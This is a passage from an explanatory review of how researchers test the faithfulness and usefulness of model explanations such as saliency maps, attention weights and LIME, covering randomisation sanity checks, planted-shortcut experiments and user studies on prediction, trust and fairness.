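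Agreement with annotators is some evidence of faithfulness when there is independent evidence that the model uses the right features. Wang and Wang note that a faithful explanation of such a model will also be plausible, so an implausible one is probably unfaithful. DFKI's catalogue reports a recommendation to score only predictions that are correct and confident. This makes it safer to assume that the model uses the right features, but doesn't establish it. For example, the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" was right 94 per cent of the time. Agreement should also be higher than a method could achieve without using the model. An edge detector, which traces outlines in any picture, could do well in the pointing game, and Nauta and colleagues cite work showing that some heat maps look much like its output.

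Plausibility is more useful for assessing a model when the explanation is known to be faithful, because an implausible highlight is then a warning about the model, as it was for the toxicity classifier. Jin and colleagues propose judging explanation methods by how well plausibility tracks something the user wants to know, such as whether the prediction is correct. For the methods they have tested so far, plausibility does not closely track how good the prediction is. One of their earlier evaluations, on two medical tasks, found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions. Another, on brain tumours, found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and prediction quality.

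## Experiments that alter the model or plant a known shortcut

Neither removal-based scores nor human annotations solve the problem that nobody has a correct explanation of an ordinary network to compare others with. Researchers can partly address this by controlling the model. They can damage a trained network and see whether its explanations change, or train a network to rely on a feature they choose, so that they know what a faithful explanation has to highlight.

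### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In their weight test, they replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random numbers, one layer after another from output to input, and recomputed the heat map at each stage. In their label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

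They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and both tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They measured the similarity of two heat maps by rank correlation (with and without the signs of the scores), SSIM (an index of how alike two images look), and a comparison of the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards the negative values at each ReLU unit, gave the same maps even when every weight was random. These maps look clear and closely resemble an edge detector's output. Because a network that has learned nothing gets the same maps, they can't help anyone find a fault in a trained network.

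When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception, the shape of a bird was still recognisable in the maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient. The rank correlation between the original and new scores stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input explains both findings. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 3, −2, 1 and −4, the products are 0, 0, 1 and −4. A random network with gradients of −1, 5, −2 and 3 gives 0, 0, −2 and 3. The rank correlation between the two sets of products is 1 without signs and −1 with them. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned, so the digit stands out.

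Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the effect of the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in integrated gradients by leaving it out. After randomisation, the SSIM for Inception was about half as high without the factor as with it. When they randomised a BERT classifier of film-review sentences, the similarity to the original explanations fell to around zero with or without the factor. A word's score is a sum over the many numbers that represent the word, and positive and negative terms cancel, so little of the input's own pattern remains.

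They recommend looking at explanations both with and without the factor. But the factor also gives integrated gradients the sum property, and without it the method measures sensitivity instead of contribution, as in the example of the two investments. The bird that stays visible is therefore a good reason not to judge these maps by eye, but it doesn't prove that the scores are independent of the model, since their signs depend heavily on it.

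### What passing or failing the test means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a faithful explanation of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, because even random filters react to strokes. The saliency maps for the two networks may therefore look alike because of the choice of pictures, even if the explanation method is sound.

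They express this in terms of causes. The task $T$ determines both how the trained model turns out and which images it has to explain, so it confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the heat map for image $x$ and model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. The tasks may include artificial ones. One of the paper's artificial tasks was to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and both highlighted the espresso and not the baboon.

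The evidence consists of example maps and covers only the weight test, but one good example is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The method still isn't safe for ordinary photographs, where its maps for trained and random networks look the same.

Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, because both methods passed their version. Sarpong and Commey treat passing as necessary but not sufficient. A program that seeded a random-number generator with a network's weights and returned the output as attribution scores would always pass.

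The result of a randomisation test also depends on the similarity measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that similarity can stay deceptively high when structure from the input survives the randomisation of the upper layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) keeps the test only as a complementary check, citing its known shortcomings. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), after full randomisation, one kind of map for a medical-image transformer kept only 11 per cent of the top tenth of image patches in the top tenth, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. Its cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the maps (1, 1.1, 0.9, 1) and (1, 0.9, 1.1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although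 the most important feature in each is the least important in the other.

Recent results also differ from those of 2018. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, reports a test on 40 pictures of apple leaves. After the final classifier was randomised, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals, and SmoothGrad maps 0.75. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 only when earlier blocks were also randomised, so the method partly failed, although its maps had changed substantially in the 2018 label test. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), by contrast, reports that integrated gradients did fairly well on a graph-based weather model, unlike in earlier work. A pass or failure therefore applies to the model, data and similarity measure used in the test, and developers should repeat the test on their own model before relying on a published result.

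### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace altered a smaller part of the model, changing only the attention weights $\alpha_t$. They studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and make their prediction from the sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.

They first compared the attention weights with other measures of importance. Across ten tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 (1 would mean perfect agreement), and correlations with the effect of leaving out one word at a time were similar. When they replaced the recurrent part of the model with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

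Next, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the change in output. For many texts the typical change was small, even when a single word had most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (or 0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but they found weights that moved the attention to "was" and left the prediction unchanged. They argue that a heat map of either set of weights is misleading, since both words can't be mainly responsible. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where changing the weights did alter positive predictions, probably because a few words there are decisive.

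This can happen because each vector $h_t$ may carry information from the whole text. If each vector alone would lead to the same output, then so will their weighted average, whatever the weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing, but not their experiment with altered attention weights. A trained component of the model normally computes these weights. Jain and Wallace bypassed it and chose new weights separately for each text, so no actual model produced them. For an average film review, the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output, so its success is hardly surprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also hold that attention provides *an* explanation, not the only possible one.

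They therefore ran different tests, using LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. They fixed all the attention weights at equal values and retrained, to see whether the task needed attention at all. On two news data sets it hardly did (F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so they dropped both. They also trained an adversary, a whole network that had to match the original's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere, by minimising

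$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}.$$

Finally, they gave the attention weights from each network to a simple model that processes one word at a time and can't learn its own attention weights. The table gives F1 scores.

| Data set | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Word model, equal weights | Word model, LSTM's weights | Word model, adversary's weights |
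|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversaries could match the LSTM's accuracy with quite different attention weights, though these were usually less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. But on three of the four data sets, the adversaries' weights were much less useful to the word model than the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about which words matter, but that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be cautious.

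The two papers disagree partly because they test different claims. The word model shows that the LSTM's attention weights pick out words informative about the label, but because it is a different model, its success doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. The adversary is also a different model, like the lender's second model that used monthly instead of yearly income, and its attention may correctly describe its own workings. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed, which makes their experiment more relevant to faithfulness, even though the network would never compute the weights they inserted. If shuffling the weights doesn't change a prediction, a heat map of them doesn't show what that prediction depended on. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

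### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted known shortcuts in the training data. They added artificial examples, equal to 20 per cent of the original data, to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To make each example, they copied a real text, inserted made-up words at random positions and set the label by a rule. In the simplest rule, one word determines the label. In another, the word determines the label only if a second, context word is also present. In a third, the order of two inserted words determines the label.

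For the two-word rules, they also put single planted words into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't learn that a strange word signals an artificial example. To check that the shortcut had worked, they tested models on new artificial examples. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7 per cent right, and models trained on the original data got 50 per cent, so the first group must have used the planted words.

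A method's precision is the share of its top one or two words that were planted. The table shows the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of data set and rule, for BERT and for an LSTM.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
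| Integrated gradients (mask baseline for BERT, zero baseline for LSTM) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME (3,000 variants of each text) | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient, which some researchers had dismissed because it has no sign, was almost perfect at finding the planted words. Averaging the same gradient's components gave poor results, presumably because positive and negative components cancel. Another research group had used the average and found planted words only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. Readers of that result could easily have concluded that gradients don't work for text.

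The best method for BERT was also unreliable for the LSTM. Its precision on the LSTM was about 0.5 for most two-word rules, the score a method gets if it always finds one word of the pair and misses the other. Input times gradient always found the word in the LSTM when the rule used only one, but its precision fell as low as 0.35 for two-word rules. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a method that performs well on one model or one simple shortcut may not do so on another.

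Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) made a different recommendation in *TextFocus*. They joined sentences from different classes into a mosaic and checked whether the scores for a class fell on that class's sentences. Integrated gradients was the best of six methods overall. The test doesn't require special training, but it assumes that the classifier gets its evidence for a class from that class's sentences, which may not be true of a classifier that uses a shortcut.

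### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who, unlike Bastings and colleagues, don't know which shortcut to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. In each case they added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images of other classes made the model assign more than 85 per cent of them to the shortcut's class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10 per cent.

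They then compared heat maps by SSIM. For plain gradients and the hospital tag, the results were as follows.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal model on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

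The gradient maps in the top row do not clearly distinguish a model that uses a visible shortcut from a normal one. The shortcut model's map is fairly similar to one that highlights only the tag, but the normal model's maps are nearly as similar, and for dogs they are more similar. Someone who saw a highlighted tag would suspect a fault in both models and be wrong about the normal one. The other methods also pointed to the tag in normal models, and none of them reliably revealed the blurred background.

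The bottom row simulates a user who has no images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations don't reveal the shortcut to such a user. These numbers support that only weakly, because by their own guide an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means two maps look rather different. The conclusion depends on whether people would notice that difference. They also don't report how similar the maps of two normal models would be, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the shortcut.

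One study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heat maps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to concepts the user defines. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts.

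Without the warning, the median rating of a shortcut model was 4 among those who saw only predictions and 3 with each kind of explanation. With the warning, it was 4 with predictions only, 3 with heat maps or training images and 2 with TCAV. Heat maps therefore lowered ratings of the faulty model but didn't lead people to reject it, even when they knew that there might be a shortcut. This result is milder than "ineffective" suggests, but the effect would be of little help to a hospital that needs to keep the model out of use.

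*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on the same problem, and concludes that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts after all. A known shortcut is better tested directly than with a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues verified their models by adding the tag to images and counting how many predictions changed, and anyone who suspects a tag can do the same.

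### Training a model to give plausible explanations

Developers who have marked the right features can use those marks in training to make a model's explanations match them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this changes what a model relies on or only how its explanations look. They pasted items of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data set at random positions on photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. The model had to recognise the clothing, and the clothing's outline served as the human rationale.

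They planted three kinds of shortcut in separate versions of the data: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background photograph, and a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training images. In the main test it matched in only 10 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes, so relying on it no longer helped. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet18) from scratch and adapted a vision transformer already trained on other photographs.

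Training minimised the usual classification error plus $\lambda$ times an extra term. Dembinsky and colleagues tried four such terms, separately and all together. Two act on the explanation. Invariance penalises gradients outside the clothing, and alignment rewards a gradient map that matches the clothing's outline. The other two act on the training images. Sufficiency also trains the model on the clothing alone against a plain background, and uncertainty trains it to give uncertain predictions when the clothing is covered.

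The terms that act on the explanation raised the share of attribution inside the outline, as intended, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy without the shortcut by 1.6 points at most. Training on masked images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in plausibility. These accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the main results use the value of $\lambda$ that did best on the same test set.

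To see what the models relied on, the researchers measured their accuracy on images with only the clothing and subtracted their accuracy on images with only the shortcut. Sufficiency shifted this difference towards the clothing most reliably when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well for tints, since the clothing keeps its tint when cut out. Invariance and alignment had weaker and less regular effects.

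The training used plain gradients as the explanation, and the gain in plausibility carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which run the model on altered images, improved less. One would expect this if the training had changed the gradients more than the model's reliance on the shortcut. A network can satisfy the penalty by making its output flat around the training images, as $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ is at $x = 2$, while still using the square in the corner.

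Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing pixels with an average value in $n$ steps. Let $a_k$ be 1 if the prediction is unchanged after $k$ steps that start with the most important pixels, and 0 otherwise, and let $b_k$ be the same for steps that start with the least important. The score is the sum of $w_k(b_k - a_k)$ over all steps, where $w_k = (1 - (k-1)/n)^3$ gives early steps the most weight. Neither type of training reliably improved the score. With backgrounds that matched the class 95 per cent of the time, sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the score fell for all six explanation methods. With the coloured square at the same strength, using all four terms improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but the score fell again. The researchers suggest that the training increased the explanations' focus on the clothing more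 than it increased the model's reliance on it.

The score may also fall for a simpler reason. A model that depends on one small square is easy to explain, because replacing that square changes its prediction. A model that uses the whole shape of a shirt has no such spot, so even a good explanation may score lower. A fall in the score after training is therefore poor evidence that the model has become worse, and comparing faithfulness scores between two models is riskier than comparing two explanations of one model.

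### When a feature helps only by cancelling noise

When researchers plant a feature, they know what the model uses, but they still have to decide which features an explanation should credit. Suppose a model estimates the weight of a lorry's cargo, $y$, from the weight of the loaded lorry, $x_1 = y + n$, and the weight of the empty lorry, $x_2 = n$. The best model, $x_1 - x_2$, is always exactly right. But if cargo and lorry weights are unrelated, $x_2$ alone gives no information about the cargo. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it removes noise from another feature.

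For a lorry that weighs 18 tonnes loaded ($x_1$) and 8 tonnes empty ($x_2$), the output is 10. With a baseline of zeros, input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give $x_1$ a score of 18 and $x_2$ a score of −8. The negative score is faithful to the model, because lowering the empty weight to 7 tonnes while keeping $x_1$ the same would raise the output to 11. However, it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that lorries that weigh more when empty actually carry less cargo.

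A benchmark that counts only features associated with $y$ as correct would mark an attribution to $x_2$ as an error, and would give a better score to an explanation that hides half of the model's calculation. A benchmark meant to measure faithfulness should count the attribution to $x_2$ as correct. Whether $x_2$ is informative by itself is also a reasonable question, but answering it requires only the data, not an explanation of the model.

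Existing benchmarks differ on this and do not always discuss it. Bastings and colleagues use a rule in which a context word appears with both labels, so it predicts neither by itself, but a method must highlight it to get full marks. Dembinsky and colleagues, by contrast, measure plausibility against outlines of the clothing. Their score would penalise an explanation for highlighting the background, even if the network sensibly used the background's tint to correct the colour of the clothing.

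The same problem can arise with a protected attribute. If a test underrates one group by a fixed amount, a model that predicts ability from the test result may use group membership to undo the error. A faithful explanation will show that the model uses the attribute, but not whether this corrects a bias or adds one.

### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Planted shortcuts are easier to find than many natural ones. They predict the label almost perfectly, they usually occupy a few words or a small area, and researchers confirm that the model depends on them before testing any explanation. A hiring model may instead draw a little information about gender from each of a hundred phrases in a CV, along with legitimate information from the same phrases. A short list of highlighted words could not explain that correctly. The experiments already show worse results as the shortcut becomes more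 spread out, from one word to two, from a tag to a blurred background, and from a square in the corner to a tint over the whole image.

Planting a shortcut also produces a new model, and a method that explains this model well may fail on the model in use. Bastings and colleagues tested only BERT and LSTM binary classifiers of English text, and they expect that models of a different size or design could give different results. Dembinsky and colleagues call for tests on natural shortcuts, especially in medical imaging.

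A method's failure on this kind of test is more informative than its success. If a method can't find a single word that determines the label in a given type of model, there is little reason to trust it with subtler shortcuts in similar models. A developer can use the protocol to rule out methods by planting a fault similar to the suspected one in the same architecture and data. But the developer must already suspect a particular fault, and the participants who had only a general warning did not reject the faulty model based on a heat map.

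## Experiments with people who use explanations

Even if people make better decisions with an explanation, that doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and is right 80 per cent of the time. A user who has noticed the pattern can get every review right by reversing the output whenever punctuation is highlighted.

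Jacovi and Goldberg point out that users of a real system will do better whenever its explanations look even slightly more plausible for correct outputs than for wrong ones, so an improvement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. A lack of improvement doesn't show that they are unfaithful either, because a faithful explanation may be too complicated to use or may describe something irrelevant to the user's decision.

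User studies measure several outcomes, which are easy to confuse.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to predict the model | Compare participants' guesses with the model's outputs | Participants learned how the model behaves |
| Quality of the final decision | Compare participants' decisions with the correct answers | Participants did the task better |
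| Trust | Ask participants to rate the model, or whether they would deploy it | Participants have a favourable attitude |
| Perceived fairness | Ask participants whether the model works in a fair way | Participants approve of the procedure as they understand it |

### Predicting what the model will do

Of these measures, the ability to predict the model is the closest to faithfulness, because people's predictions are checked against the model's own outputs. Suppose the toxicity classifier would remove a harmless comment that names a religious group. A false highlight on the insult in another comment is more convincing than a highlight on the identity word, but someone who has seen it will wrongly expect the site to leave the harmless comment up. Someone who has seen the identity word highlighted will correctly expect the site to remove the comment.

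However, the explanation must not reveal the model's output. If participants can see the highlights while they predict, even the punctuation system passes the test, because a participant who sees highlighted commas in a clearly positive review can infer that the model called it negative. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore had participants study explanations of some inputs and predict the outputs for others.

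Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They used two networks, one that classified excerpts from film reviews and one that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Two of the methods, LIME and Anchor, are input-based. Anchor gives a short rule, such as that the output is very likely when a certain word is present. The third method, Prototype, is a network that classifies an input by its similarity to learned examples and shows the closest one. The fourth lists edits that would reverse the prediction, and the fifth combines the other four.

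In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted the outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the correct label.

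With LIME, accuracy on the census data rose by 11.3 percentage points (with a 95 per cent margin of error of 8.8), from an average of about 71 per cent. On film reviews it rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of 9.6. Prototype raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. No other effect was statistically significant. The evidence for even these two gains is modest, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance. Participants also took each test twice, so practice may account for some of the gains.

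Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating on film reviews, where it made almost no difference to accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For reviews, they estimate that a rating of 5 instead of 4 is associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. There could be a small relationship, but ratings are a poor substitute for testing how well participants predict the system's output.

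One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how the test can expose an unfaithful explanation. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, which implied that no small edit would change the output. But replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed it to negative, so anyone relying on LIME's weights would have predicted the wrong output. However, "devoid events" is not natural English, so the test shares the main weakness of removal-based scores. Hase and Bansal accept that their edited reviews are unrealistic, but want to cover everything a model might do.

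In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger experiment with images. They recruited 1,150 workers on Mechanical Turk and analysed responses from about 240 for each of three tasks. In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it separated the leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, even when they look carefully. In the third, a standard network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

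Each participant saw heat maps from one of six methods, no maps at all, or control maps that marked visually striking areas without using the model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without seeing any maps. The table shows each group's accuracy over the three rounds, divided by that of the group with no maps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

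| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped participants predict the model's outputs for the huskies and wolves. By the last round, those who had studied its maps predicted 84 per cent correctly, compared with 63 per cent for those without maps. Grad-CAM did not help significantly with the leaves, although plain gradients did, and no method helped with the foxes.

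Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show where to look but not what matters there. If a map highlights the ears of both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model uses their shape or colour. An automatic measure of visual similarity found that the highlighted regions of the two classes were most alike in the fox task, which supports this idea. However, three tasks are too few to confirm it.

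The control maps help rule out the possibility that participants did better merely because a map made them pay more attention. The control scores are close to 1, and one is above it, so Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none is too strong.

They also compared these results with a faithfulness score based on deleting the highest-scoring pixels. Methods with better scores were no more useful to participants, and if anything slightly less useful. The deletion score may measure faithfulness badly, or the more faithful maps may have been harder to read; the experiment doesn't show which. The result is a good reason not to use deletion scores to predict whether a map will help people, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

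Like AXE, a prediction test can reward a false explanation when features are correlated. For example, an explanation that names monthly income can help participants predict the decisions of a lender's model that actually uses yearly income. A counterfactual test avoids this if the researchers change one of the two features and leave the other alone. A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, because participants may have misread or forgotten it. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned once the examples were out of sight. Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the training images for that reason.

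A language model can replace the participants, which makes such tests much faster. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can bypass the explanation. If it can work out the answer from the input alone, its success is no evidence that the explanation was informative.

### Trusting explanations too much

In practice, model builders are the main audience for explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model of income trained on census data. Some used SHAP charts. Others used charts from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature, so its charts can show each function exactly.

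The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and participants found 2.5 of them on average. Ten participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to guide improvements. But only one to four people noticed each of the four faults planted in the data columns. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

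For one of these faults, the researchers replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. A participant saw the spike in the chart and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart described the model faithfully, but the participant mistakenly treated that as a reason to believe the model. A more faithful chart would not have prevented this mistake. The chart could have helped someone find the fault, but only if they had asked why one year of age should matter so much.

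*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, describes a similar pattern in earlier research. When a system's decision is correct but its explanation is flawed, most people try to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the decision. They are more likely to question the decision if the visual and written explanations conflict.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were about as willing to deploy it and no more likely to mention suspicions. Across all conditions, 18 per cent rated the model's readiness low and 14 per cent rated it neutral, so about two-thirds thought it was ready. People with more experience of machine learning gave lower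 ratings.

Few participants understood the charts. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe the axis that showed the scores for a single prediction, and only 1.9 per cent could do so for the model as a whole. Some expected the tools to check automatically for social bias. One concluded from SHAP charts that the model "does not seem to be very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias". A low score for gender doesn't justify that conclusion, because other columns, such as occupation, may be proxies for gender.

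In the survey, many data scientists were ready to deploy a model they had little reason to trust. This doesn't show that the charts made them willing, because every participant saw charts of some kind, and a group without any might have been just as willing. The experiment with shortcuts in dog pictures included a group that saw no heat maps, and it found that heat maps made people somewhat less willing to recommend a faulty model.

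Trust ratings also don't show what people do when they have to decide. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting a system's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system. It measures participants' use of the system's predictions separately from their trust in it.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it accompanies. They gave 27 people puzzles with one panel of a pattern missing. Participants first answered alone. They then saw an AI model's answer, followed by an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was an occlusion heat map in some trials and text written by a language model in others.

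| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy, but only the explanation raised confidence, and it did so slightly and without improving accuracy. The table combines heat maps with written explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the heat maps.

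In a second study, 100 people solved similar puzzles with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only its answer did about as well as those who also saw a heat map, a written explanation or the AI's probability for each option. The four groups got between 53 and 61 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 25 per cent for people without AI. With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

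Written explanations did help in a third study, which used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5 per cent right, against 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its answers. Those who saw explanations accepted more of the model's correct answers (89 per cent against 63) and corrected more of its mistakes (48 per cent against 28). They also did better than the model alone, which got 60 per cent right.

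This result doesn't carry over to heat maps, which the third study did not include, and it doesn't show that the written explanations were faithful. A reader can check each step of an argument against the question, and a sound argument supports the answer even if the model reached that answer in some other way. A heat map of the same question would show which words influenced the model but give the reader no argument to check.

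### Perceived fairness and fairer decisions

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested how the style of an explanation affects whether people consider a model fair. They asked 160 Mechanical Turk workers to judge predictions of whether American defendants would reoffend. The data came from COMPAS, a commercial system that scores this risk for judges. For each of six defendants, participants made their own prediction and then saw the model's prediction with an explanation. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

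The experiment used four styles of explanation. Two described the model or its data as a whole, giving either the weight of every feature or statistics on how often people with each characteristic had reoffended. The other two explained the individual case, giving either the number of people with the same features who had the predicted outcome or the changes that would have reversed the prediction. Half of the participants judged a model trained on the raw data, and the other half judged one trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. Race had a weight of 0.177 in the first model and −0.036 in the second. For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the first model's prediction.

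Participants rated the adjusted model as fairer, and they rated cases as less fair when race could reverse the prediction. The list of changes made these cases stand out most because it showed that a defendant of another race would have had a different result. Fairness ratings in this experiment therefore reflected real differences between models and cases.

However, the fairness ratings also depended on who was judging. About a third of the participants considered the use of race neutral or fair, and they did not rate the raw-data model as less fair. Participants also tended to give lower ratings when the explanation relied on similar cases than when it showed feature weights, although this difference was only marginally significant. The models were the same in every style, so the explanations must have caused the difference. A company might therefore get better fairness ratings by changing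 the explanation without changing the model.

Even the explanation style that best exposed the problem would not have revealed it for most defendants. Race had the same weight in every prediction, but changing it could reverse only predictions very close to the threshold, which applied to 23 people in the test data. For everyone else, the list of changes left race out, although race had affected their scores too. Someone who saw only one of those explanations could reasonably conclude that the model did not use race.

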